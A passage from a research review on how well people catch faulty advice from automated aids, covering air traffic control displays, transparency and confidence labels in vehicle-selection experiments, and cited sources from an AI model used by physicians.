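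Reising and Sanderson (2004) tested part of this worry with a simulated pasteurisation plant. They compared an ecological interface with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full or a minimum set of sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological interface and the full set. But having fewer sensors hurt performance more with the ecological interface than with the conventional one. With the minimum set, people did slightly worse with the ecological interface than with the conventional one, though the difference was not significant.

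The independent-source principle would predict this. An ecological interface helps by showing relations between readings, so it can lose more of its value when sensors are missing and the computer has to estimate their readings. A buyer who pays for the new display but saves money on sensors could lose most of the benefit.

St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) got a more reassuring result when they made the sensors in the two-reservoir simulation increasingly unreliable. Bijsterbosch reports that this had no significant effect on how well people controlled the process with an ecological interface, and that they did no worse than people whose display had one indicator per sensor. However, an operator may keep a process steady by making frequent corrections without ever suspecting that a sensor is wrong.

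People may not consult a good second source even when it is on the screen. *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005) found that people who had trained on a simulated machine adapted poorly when one of its redundant instruments failed. Experience with a reliable instrument can therefore weaken the protection a backup should provide. Showing both sources in one picture should reduce this problem because the overseer doesn't have to decide to consult the backup, but she still has to notice that they disagree.

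Some control engineers argue that a computer should diagnose faulty sensors automatically, by comparing their readings with a model of the system, instead of relying on the controller to notice the fault. Ecological designers reply that such a model only covers the faults its builders anticipated. For a lagging position report, the engineers have the better argument, because the computer already has the aircraft's position from both radar and ADS-B. A simple rule could raise an alarm whenever the two differ by more than about a mile, even at distances where no controller could see the mismatch. The display is more useful for faults that nobody thought to write a rule for.

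## Did such a display help people diagnose faulty air traffic advice?

Highlighting which triangle belonged to which aircraft helped people diagnose a bad position report in complex traffic, but did not reliably lead them to reject advice that relied on that report. Clark Borst, Vincent Bijsterbosch, René van Paassen and Max Mulder published this result in 2017 from an experiment with 16 people at Delft University of Technology. The 2015 thesis and a 2016 conference paper by Bijsterbosch and the same colleagues appear to report the same experiment, so the three count as one piece of evidence. The thesis is still worth comparing with the 2017 paper because they use different scoring and analysis.

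### The task

The participants were nine master's students, four doctoral students and three professors. None had worked as a controller, but all had used the solution space diagram in earlier experiments. Each supervised a simulated sector with about 11 aircraft, all at the same altitude. From time to time, the software recommended a new course or speed for one aircraft, either to avoid a conflict or to send it to its exit point. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, then pressed "accept" or "reject". If they pressed neither within 30 seconds, the software would carry out the advice. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so the aircraft covered 90 seconds of flight in those 30 seconds.

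All participants could open the diagram for any aircraft. Half could also follow means-ends links by clicking on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or hovering over an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The other half had to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

In the scenarios with a fault, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which created a false safe area on the diagram. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and told participants that a computer had generated it. They aimed the faulty advice at the false safe area, so it looked correct.

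Each participant supervised four measured scenarios of just over three minutes, covering simple and complex traffic with and without a fault. In simple traffic, the aircraft flew in orderly streams that crossed near the centre of the sector. In complex traffic, the crossing points were scattered, which left each aircraft fewer safe options. According to Bijsterbosch's thesis, an average of 72% of the diagram was free of conflict in simple traffic and 51% in complex traffic.

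| Scenario | Sound advice on conflicts | Faulty advice on conflicts | Sound advice on exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no fault | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Simple, fault | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex, no fault | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Complex, fault | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **6** |

Participants first completed ten training runs, which included two position faults. The researchers warned them that position reports could be wrong and told them to check the advice against both the diagram and the radar picture. Participants knew that a report could misplace an aircraft along its path or to one side of it, but not which error to expect or how many aircraft would have one.

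To measure diagnosis, the researchers asked participants to think aloud. Participants got credit if they identified the right aircraft and explained that its broadcast position lagged behind its radar position. The researchers also recorded participants' responses to the advice, how long they took, how many diagrams they opened, their workload and their commands to aircraft.

### What the links changed

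The 2017 paper by Bijsterbosch and colleagues reports these differences between the groups:

| Measure | People with the links, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, complex traffic | More often (H(1) = 4.01, p = 0.046) |
| Correct diagnosis, simple traffic | No significant difference |
| Correct rejections | More, but not significantly |
| Response time, simple traffic with a fault | Longer (p = 0.046) |
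| Diagrams opened, simple traffic with a fault | More (p = 0.035) |
| Agreement ratings | Lower in simple traffic, with or without a fault (p = 0.032 for the interaction with complexity) |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Commands to aircraft | 167 against 182, not significant |

H comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares how the members of each group rank. The researchers had expected the links to save time and reduce the number of diagrams people opened. In simple traffic with a fault, people with the links instead took longer and opened more diagrams. Extra checking is welcome when advice is wrong, but here it did not lead to significantly more diagnoses.

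According to the thesis, people in both groups noticed that something was wrong, and the links helped mainly with diagnosis, that is, finding the aircraft responsible. The ratings in the 2017 paper fit this, since participants overall agreed less with the advice and reported more workload when there was a fault. In complex traffic, someone who distrusts a triangle may see several aircraft that could have caused it, and the links let them identify the right one with one click.

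Some participants misdiagnosed the fault, thinking the aircraft was to one side of its reported path, which would make its triangle too wide or too narrow. They concluded that the advice was safe but left too much or too little room, so they accepted it and then adjusted the aircraft's course. Because they had not found the real fault, they soon had to intervene again.

Bijsterbosch's thesis gives the number of wrong decisions in each group:

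| | Without the links | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice accepted | 38 of 48 (79%) | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Sound advice rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |

At face value, the links led to more correct rejections and almost no extra false ones. If we pool the participants and use the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, faulty advice looked about 0.5 standard deviations more suspicious than sound advice when participants lacked the links, and about 0.9 when they had them. But the decisions were not independent, and a few people strongly affected the totals. Two participants with the links rejected nearly all the faulty advice, while another rejected none of it.

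Participants accepted 67 of 96 faulty recommendations (70%), a high rate for people who knew the diagram well and had just heard a warning about bad position reports. They may not have believed every recommendation they accepted.

### Accepting advice to gain control

The simulator let participants steer an aircraft only after the software had issued advice about it and they had accepted the advice, rejected it or let it expire. Ten of the 16, including most of those with the links, opened the diagrams as soon as a scenario began and planned their own solutions. When advice arrived, they accepted or rejected it to get control, then steered the aircraft as they had planned.

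Bijsterbosch and colleagues suggest that people may have favoured "accept" because it sat above "reject". Accepting could also save work. A participant who accepted advice on a conflict needed at least one command, to put the aircraft back on course for its exit, while one who rejected it needed at least two.

A participant could therefore identify the lagging aircraft aloud, press "accept", and immediately steer to a safe heading. That would count as a missed fault even though she had diagnosed it and prevented the harm. This helps explain why people with the links often diagnosed the fault correctly in complex traffic without rejecting much more of the faulty advice.

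Rejections could be misleading too. The thesis describes participants who rejected sound advice and then gave the aircraft nearly the same instruction themselves. If counted alone, these rejections would look like disagreement with the software, but the participants may only have wanted to be in charge.

A separate "take control" button would have removed this reason for accepting advice. Real systems also need one if an organisation intends to judge its overseers by which advice they accept and reject. Measuring what happened to the aircraft would also help. In the thesis, aircraft came too close to each other less often in the group with the links, but the difference was not significant.

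Participants responded to every recommendation before it expired at 30 seconds, so the software never acted on its own. The experiment therefore can't show how often a distracted controller would let faulty advice take effect by doing nothing.

### A quicker way to search

The fastest way to use the links was to start from the advice. A participant could click on the triangles closest to the recommended course and speed, see which aircraft had caused them, and check whether each triangle pointed towards its aircraft on the radar. If several triangles overlapped, she could hover over the few candidate aircraft to tell the triangles apart. Someone who only hovered might have to try most of the 11 aircraft.

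Only three of the eight people with the links discovered this strategy, and two of them rejected most of the faulty advice. The researchers had not taught it, to avoid influencing how people used the display. Most participants preferred hovering, and three never clicked on a triangle in the measured scenarios, according to the thesis. One participant's reason was that if she was inspecting another aircraft when advice arrived, her clicks still applied to that aircraft's diagram until she selected the one the advice was about.

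The strategy probably helped, but this evidence is weak because careful people may be more likely both to discover a good strategy and to reject bad advice. One person without the links also rejected nearly all the faulty advice, so the strategy was not essential. A fair test would give everyone the links and teach the strategy to a randomly chosen half.

### How strong is the evidence?

The result for diagnosis is fragile because each group had only eight people. If seven people with the links and three without them had made the right diagnosis, H would be 4.00, almost exactly the reported value. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives p = 0.12 for that split.

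The researchers also made more than a dozen comparisons between the groups, so one or two could easily have been significant by chance. Correcting for only the two comparisons of diagnosis, in simple and complex traffic, would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the reported p-value of 0.046 is above that.

The results also depended on the scoring and the statistical tests. In the thesis, Bijsterbosch credited anyone who found the right aircraft, and the links made a significant difference in both simple traffic (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022). The 2017 paper also required a correct explanation, and the difference in simple traffic was no longer significant. The longer response times and extra inspections were significant in the paper but not in the thesis, which used different tests. Some of the discrepancies may also arise because the thesis describes two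 rounds of seven scenarios, while the paper describes one.

Thinking aloud is an imperfect measure of diagnosis because it misses faults that participants work out silently. The links may also have made a correct diagnosis easier to put into words, because they highlighted the aircraft that the participant had to identify. Thinking aloud is still the best measure in the experiment, since the button presses reflected both participants' judgements about the advice and their wish for control.

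The experiment provides little evidence about rare faults. The researchers added three scenarios without advice to make faults seem unusual, so faults occurred in only two of the seven scenarios. But six of the 16 recommendations were wrong, a fault rate of 37.5%. Among recommendations for resolving conflicts, the rate was 60%. A participant who rejected all the conflict advice and accepted all the exit advice would have caught every fault while rejecting only four correct recommendations.

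Participants had also practised with faults and knew that more could come. The experiment can therefore suggest that links help people find the cause of a fault once they are suspicious, but it can't show whether links would make a trusting person suspicious. In the earlier studies of automation that failed only once, people's main difficulty was becoming suspicious.

According to the thesis, some participants became reluctant to accept even sound advice after meeting a fault, especially if they met one in their first scenarios. A single lagging aircraft caused all three faults in a scenario, so someone who diagnosed it early had a large advantage with the remaining faults.

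Scripting the advice ensured that every participant received the same recommendations at the same times. But to direct aircraft into the false safe area, the researchers sometimes had to script advice that broke the rules of the air, the conventions about which aircraft gives way. A participant who knew those conventions could reject faulty advice because it looked odd, without noticing the bad position report. This would count as a correct rejection but not as a diagnosis.

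Professional controllers might do better because they know traffic well, or worse because they would be new to the diagram. They would also have firmer habits for resolving conflicts, which could make them more likely to object to sound advice.

### Insight or compliance?

Bijsterbosch and colleagues see a dilemma in their results. A display that shows all the safe options helps a controller judge the one the software recommends, but it may also lead her to prefer another option even when the advice is sound.

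The evidence for the dilemma is mixed. People with the links gave more commands that changed only an aircraft's speed (39 against 24), which suggests that they saw solutions the others overlooked. They also gave lower agreement ratings in simple traffic, which suggests that they disagreed more with sound advice. But they rejected nine sound recommendations, barely more than the eight rejected by people without the links. They gave 30% more commands than the minimum the task required, compared with 42% more for the others, so the extra insight did not lead to more intervention overall.

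Disagreeing with sound advice may do little harm if the controller replaces one safe heading with another. It matters more when she is short of time or her own solution creates new problems. Some participants steered aircraft towards conflicts with distant traffic, which they had to resolve later. They did this partly because the simulator would not let them command the aircraft they most wanted to move. A system that shows controllers more options should therefore also let them use those options.

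The software could also recommend what the controller would have done anyway. Bijsterbosch and colleagues cite research by Westin and colleagues (2016) indicating that people may resist advice that does not match how they work. The thesis proposes recording each participant's preferred solutions first and basing the advice on them. According to the 2017 paper, this would be difficult to tune because it depends on how consistently a person responds to the same situation.

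Matching advice to the controller's style should reduce false rejections, so the remaining rejections would be a better sign that she has found a fault. But it could also make faulty advice more convincing. If the software recommends her usual turn based on a lagging position report, she has one less reason to check the data because the choice is familiar. An experiment would need to include faulty advice in her own style to test whether matching also makes her miss more faults.

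### Later displays for air traffic control

In a follow-up at Delft, *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) tested whether the diagram affects how people think after they stop using it. They taught 16 novices five rules of thumb for resolving conflicts, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half of the novices also trained with the diagram. On the second day, the researchers tested everyone without it on five three-aircraft conflicts. They excluded one outlier from each group.

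The groups did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised and resolved the conflicts. But people who had trained with the diagram sent aircraft on shorter detours in four of the five conflicts. They also weighed possible solutions against wider goals more often, in 11 of 35 runs compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. These counts depend on how well people described their thinking, and Borst and colleagues did not test whether independent analysts would code the comments the same way.

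The novices received no automated advice and had no bad data to find, so the study does not show that training with the diagram makes people better overseers. Its results are consistent with the 2017 finding that people who can see more of the situation start to plan their own solutions. This could help when the advice is wrong, but it takes time that a controller may not have.

*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced a related display in 2024 to help controllers resolve conflicts. The paper says such displays support controllers effectively but do not necessarily make operations more efficient, and often fail to yield the best solution. Controllers at Maastricht use the display to find solutions themselves, so its adoption doesn't show that it helps people catch faults in a machine's recommendations.

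Zou and colleagues propose combining the display with an algorithm that plans whole routes around other traffic. Its fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a route in a simulated Dutch sector, quick enough for controllers to try alternatives as they work. Controllers could also inspect the constraints that ruled out other routes. But the researchers did not test the algorithm with users, and they distinguish a process that someone can trace from one that controllers understand.

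A British proposal from January 2026 would show controllers less by default. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a rule-based planner for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Before recommending a manoeuvre, it simulates up to an hour of traffic, allowing for wind, slow responses from pilots and lost radio contact. Controllers would normally see the planned paths, the points where aircraft need instructions, and any conflicts between aircraft, along with suggested solutions. They could also ask to see how the software had classified a conflict and why it had chosen a particular strategy.

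Kent and colleagues argue that showing all the reasoning during routine work would overload controllers. Their design might also avoid some of the disagreement seen at Delft, since it presents a plan instead of every safe alternative. To bring the software's advice closer to controllers' practice, they suggest asking controllers which solutions they would have preferred and using the answers to extend and re-rank its strategies. British controllers have reviewed the planning logic and found it broadly familiar, but nobody has yet tested the two-level display with them.

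Offering reasoning on request makes sense for diagnosis, but the controller must first have a reason to ask for it. The reasoning may also fail to reveal bad data, because errors in the data would carry through to the software's decisions, as Kent and colleagues acknowledge. To catch a lagging position report, the controller would still need her default screen to show an independent position for the aircraft.

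## Does showing how a decision aid weighed its options help?

Showing people how software reached its advice can make their decisions more accurate. In the most-studied task, however, nearly all the gain came from people accepting more good advice, and they caught hardly any more faults. The displays in these experiments show the software's calculation, unlike an ecological interface, which shows the situation the advice is about.

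### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It has three levels, each adding to the one before. The examples in the table come from a task in which software recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a ground robot, for a search mission.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
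|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's purpose and plan | It recommends the drone and gives most weight to a quick arrival |
| 2 | Its reasoning | By its calculation, the drone will arrive sooner but use more fuel |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | A storm will probably add about 10 minutes to the drone's flight |

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which used this model. They note that researchers have interpreted the model's levels differently, so two experiments on "high transparency" may have tested quite different displays.

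### What a person can check in one mission

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 of these missions each. On every mission, a map showed two vehicles, their routes to a search area, and figures for each vehicle's travel time, visibility to others and fuel use. Lower was better on all three, and percentages showed how much each mattered. Four symbols on the map stood for conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's figures only if they were on its route.

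The software recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to choose between Plan A and Plan B. Afterwards she learned whether the advice and her own choice had been right.

Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight. The drone would take 20 minutes and the ground robot 26, but a storm on the drone's route adds 10 minutes, so the robot is the better choice. If the software leaves out the storm, it recommends the drone.

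With low transparency, the student sees a table whose taller rows mark the more important figures. To catch the fault, she has to find the storm on the map or in a list of alerts and do the sum herself. With high transparency, the table also shows which vehicle the software rates as better on each figure, and three bar charts show its arithmetic. The drone's bar reads 20 minutes, with no storm symbol above it and a green border marking it as the faster vehicle. The student can compare the chart with the map to see that the advice is wrong and why.

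The software could also include the storm but add the wrong number of minutes. Some errors did not change the advice. If the storm added only 3 minutes, the drone would still be faster, so the recommendation would be right even if the chart left the storm out. One in ten of the missions with correct advice contained a harmless error like this, so students could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

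All of these faults were in the software's reasoning. The map was always right, so the student could check the chart against an independent source.

### Most of the gain is in accepting good advice

The advice was right on 75% of missions. Each student did 100 missions with high transparency and 100 with low.

| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
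| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. In 100 missions, students with high transparency made about four more correct choices. Of these, 3.75 came from accepting more of the 75 right recommendations and only 0.25 from rejecting more of the 25 wrong ones.

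Sensitivity still rose, because it depends on both the share of faults caught and the share of correct advice rejected. Students also became more willing to accept advice, which is sensible if both kinds of error are equally bad and three quarters of the advice is correct. But it meant they caught fewer faults than their improved sensitivity allowed. Pooling the students and using the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, we estimate that with high transparency they would have caught about 81% of faults if they had kept rejecting 14% of correct advice. Instead, they rejected 9% of it and caught 73% of faults.

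The bar charts may also have both helped and misled students when the advice was wrong. The missing storm symbol was a clue to the fault, but the neat sum and the green border made the wrong vehicle look like the better one. When the advice was right, students could use the chart to correct their own arithmetic mistakes. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not track where students looked.

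A related experiment in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured how often participants checked the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. With more transparency, they used the calculator less and were no more accurate. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice. Participants could therefore catch more faults when motivated to check, but greater transparency seems to have reduced that motivation.

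Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six of their group's experiments on the vehicle task. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity, saved time and reduced workload, but the gain in sensitivity again came from accepting good advice, not from rejecting bad advice. The pattern is therefore not limited to one experiment, but all six came from the same research group and used much the same display, so they can't show how general it is.

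### Evidence from other tasks

The wider literature is more favourable but harder to interpret. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, three experiments found that transparency helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. However, their more detailed account reports both improvements for only one of the experiments, and more accurate decisions overall for the other two. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) found a large benefit for accuracy, but it also found that people depended more on the automation.

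The sources conflict about whether transparency has ever made decisions worse. Van de Merwe and colleagues write that no study reported a decline in decision accuracy, but Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and reduced their sensitivity. The two accounts may rest on comparisons between different levels of transparency. In an earlier review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara noted that the highest level did not always produce the best outcome.

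In 12 of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, the participants were not experts in the work. One exception is a set of experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. When control room displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster and noticed more deviations. When a single automated agent ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on separate screens, operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less. The review suggests that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. An explanation can therefore make a fault harder to notice if people read it instead of the evidence.

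A simpler kind of explanation may help whether the advice is good or bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a ship to avoid collisions, with help from software that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told the students beforehand that the software considered the navigation rules as well as safety and efficiency. In an earlier experiment, the software had ignored those rules.

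| | Earlier experiment | With the rules included and explained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice to turn left, against the usual rule | 48% | 61% |
| Followed wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

Both changes are in the right direction, which is a reason to run a randomised test. They don't prove that the explanation worked, because the comparison is between different groups of students, the software had changed as well as the explanation, and each student received only four wrong recommendations.

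### Confidence labels

An aid can also show a confidence level without explaining the reasons for it. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the students saw a label on every recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the other 64 saw none. The researchers told the first group that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and these figures were accurate.

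The labels made no difference overall. Students with labels accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them. Yet the students who had labels clearly used them. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
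| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Correct choices overall | 82% | 88% |
| Correct choices if a student accepted everything | 60% | 90% |

The labels changed how much evidence students needed before they rejected advice, but not how well they told wrong advice from right. Students rejected "highly confident" advice too readily, even though they missed more than a third of the faults in it. They would have made slightly more correct choices by accepting all of it unread. The criterion formula for equally serious errors gives the same result, and it shows that students rejected "somewhat confident" advice about as readily as they should have.

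That conclusion depends on how serious each kind of error is. If choosing the wrong vehicle would endanger a crew and needlessly rejecting the advice would waste only a minute, students should have been more suspicious of both kinds of advice.

High transparency did not change the effect of the confidence labels. The researchers had hoped that the label "somewhat confident" would prompt students to study the bar charts, and that the charts would then help them find the fault. Students did take longer on missions with that label, but the charts helped no more on those missions than on others.

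The labels might have helped more if time had been short. Students had 25 seconds for each decision and took about 11 on average when they decided correctly, so they had time to check every recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded warnings did improve performance in experiments where people had a second task.

Confidence labels also help more when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. In a study of aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so always rejecting it would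 have meant rejecting more good advice than bad.

Numbers alone do not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students a percentage with each recommendation. Students who saw the percentages followed 61% of wrong advice, compared with 51% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages also understated how much the software's accuracy varied. Advice rated at 75% to 80% was always right, while advice rated at 65% to 69% was right only 59% of the time.

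### Reasoning on request

If people ignore an explanation that is always on the screen, they might pay more attention to one they asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The advice was wrong on 20% of missions. In some missions the students got low or high transparency automatically, and in others they could choose.

Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it carried no penalty. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, students chose it for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9), but not significantly more often when more money was at stake. Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than a fixed display did.

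This is a weak test of the idea, because high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, even when students had no choice. The way students used the option is still informative, because difficulty is a poor guide to where faults are. The software can leave a storm out of an easy mission too. The proposed display for Agent Mallard would give air traffic controllers its reasoning on request, so they would also have to judge when to ask.

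Telling people to look more carefully has not worked well either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants with miscalibrated trust received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. High transparency improved accuracy, but the message did not.

### Reasoning without a recommendation

Another possibility is that the recommendation itself discourages people from examining the reasoning. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the software's final scores, and others saw how it had calculated them. The recommendations were wrong 17.5% of the time.

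Without a recommendation, students were right 94% of the time about whether the software's information was accurate, compared with 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and suggests that students checked the information slightly more carefully when they had to decide for themselves. But without a recommendation they chose the right vehicle less often (85% of the time, compared with 89%) and took about a second longer to make correct decisions.

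The extra information improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation. Students given both chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with the 82.5% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. However, the difference between the information's effects with and without a recommendation was not statistically significant, so the evidence that it needs a recommendation to be useful is weak.

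These are averages over all missions, most of which had good advice. Removing the recommendation takes away help on those missions, so it could lower the average even if it also protected people from following bad advice in the rare cases when the software was wrong. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same students on only the missions where the software's calculation pointed to the wrong vehicle.

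### From a 25% fault rate to 1%

Transparency seems to help less with catching faults as the aid becomes more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 participants 120 missions each. The aid's information was accurate on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the rest. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores, while others also saw its arithmetic.

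People who saw the arithmetic rejected 76% of wrong advice when the software was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. With the more reliable software, people who saw only the final scores did about as well, rejecting 67%. The arithmetic did help with good advice. People who saw only the scores made more mistakes with good advice when the software was less reliable, but those who saw the arithmetic did not.

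The drop from 76% to 65% is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The more reliable software gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and in some of those the recommendation was still right, so each person encountered very few real faults. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the arithmetic less closely when the software was usually right. They did not measure where people looked, so people may instead have looked at the arithmetic and not understood it.

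A fault rate of 1% would be well outside the range tested in these experiments. Suppose the acceptance and rejection rates from the 2024 experiment held over 10,000 missions, 100 of them with wrong advice.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 72 | 73 |
| Right advice rejected | 1,386 | 891 |
| Objections that are correct | 5% | 8% |

High transparency would prevent 495 needless rejections and catch one extra fault. But people would still choose correctly only 91% of the time, while someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Few people would keep rejecting advice so often once they noticed this, so these rates would change.

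If people instead kept the same sensitivity and used the criterion that is best when misses and false alarms are equally bad, they would catch about 5% of faults with low transparency and 14% with high. By this calculation, transparency helps more when faults are rare, because people then need strong evidence to object and the bar charts provide it. But the calculation assumes that people would study the charts as closely on the ten-thousandth mission as students did when one recommendation in four was wrong.

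Students in the 2024 experiment also had unusually good practice. They learned in training that the software made mistakes, and each of them met 50 faults, with feedback after every one. At a 1% fault rate, they would have met two. Practice seems to matter, because in the second of the 2025 experiments on optional transparency, high transparency improved sensitivity in the last 50 missions, after students had already met about 20 faults, but not in the first 50. Gegoff and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may have influenced their results and may not be available in real operations.

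If researchers repeated the 2024 experiment at a 1% fault rate, each student would have to make decisions for more than seven hours with each display to encounter 25 faults. Researchers could instead give each person one fault late in the session and show the arithmetic to a randomly chosen half. They would then need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who catch the fault.

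## Do citations and written reasoning from AI models help?

Citations and written reasoning help an overseer when they let her check an AI model's answer with less work than finding the answer herself. Otherwise they tend to make her more willing to accept whatever the model recommends. The software in the vehicle experiments followed a few fixed rules, so its display could show the actual arithmetic. Nobody can do that for a large language model or an image classifier, whose answers come from millions or billions of learned numbers. Developers instead offer links to sources, highlighted regions of an image, or written reasoning. Some of these let the overseer check the answer independently, but others give her only the model's own account.

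### Checking a maze is easier than solving it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they make an answer easier to verify. The paper's example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the AI also draws a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. On Fok and Weld's view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the AI found the exit by following that path.

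The maze example also shows the limits of such a check. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the AI recommends one of three exits as the nearest and draws only the path to it, the person can confirm that the path is open but not that the exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

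Even a poor adviser can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Her accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Fok and Weld use the term complementary performance for cases like this, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

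Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three cases, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, which have definite answers. No explanation can let people verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome has not happened yet.

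### Physicians with cited sources

Citations seem well suited to verification because a source such as a clinical guideline exists independently of the AI's answer. But the AI system chooses which passages to show, and a passage can cover the right disease and drug without answering the question.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how physicians use such citations. The system tested, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed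 their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), and the published counts are detailed enough to separate those decisions from the rest.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
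| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |
| Physician judged at least one citation supportive | 522 (81%) | 46 (50%) |

Seeing CORA's answer raised physicians' accuracy by 16 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 18 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was still below the 87.5% they would have reached by accepting every answer. If they had adopted CORA's answer whenever it was right and kept their own otherwise, they would have reached 94%.

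The last row of the table shows how well the citations worked as a check. A physician who rejected every answer without a supportive citation would have caught half of the faults and rejected 19% of the right answers. Under the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, this is a sensitivity of about 0.9 standard deviations. Answers without apparent support were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 8% for answers that seemed to have some, so a lack of support was a useful warning, although apparent support was less reassuring than it looked.

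Physicians' decisions depended heavily on this judgement when they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
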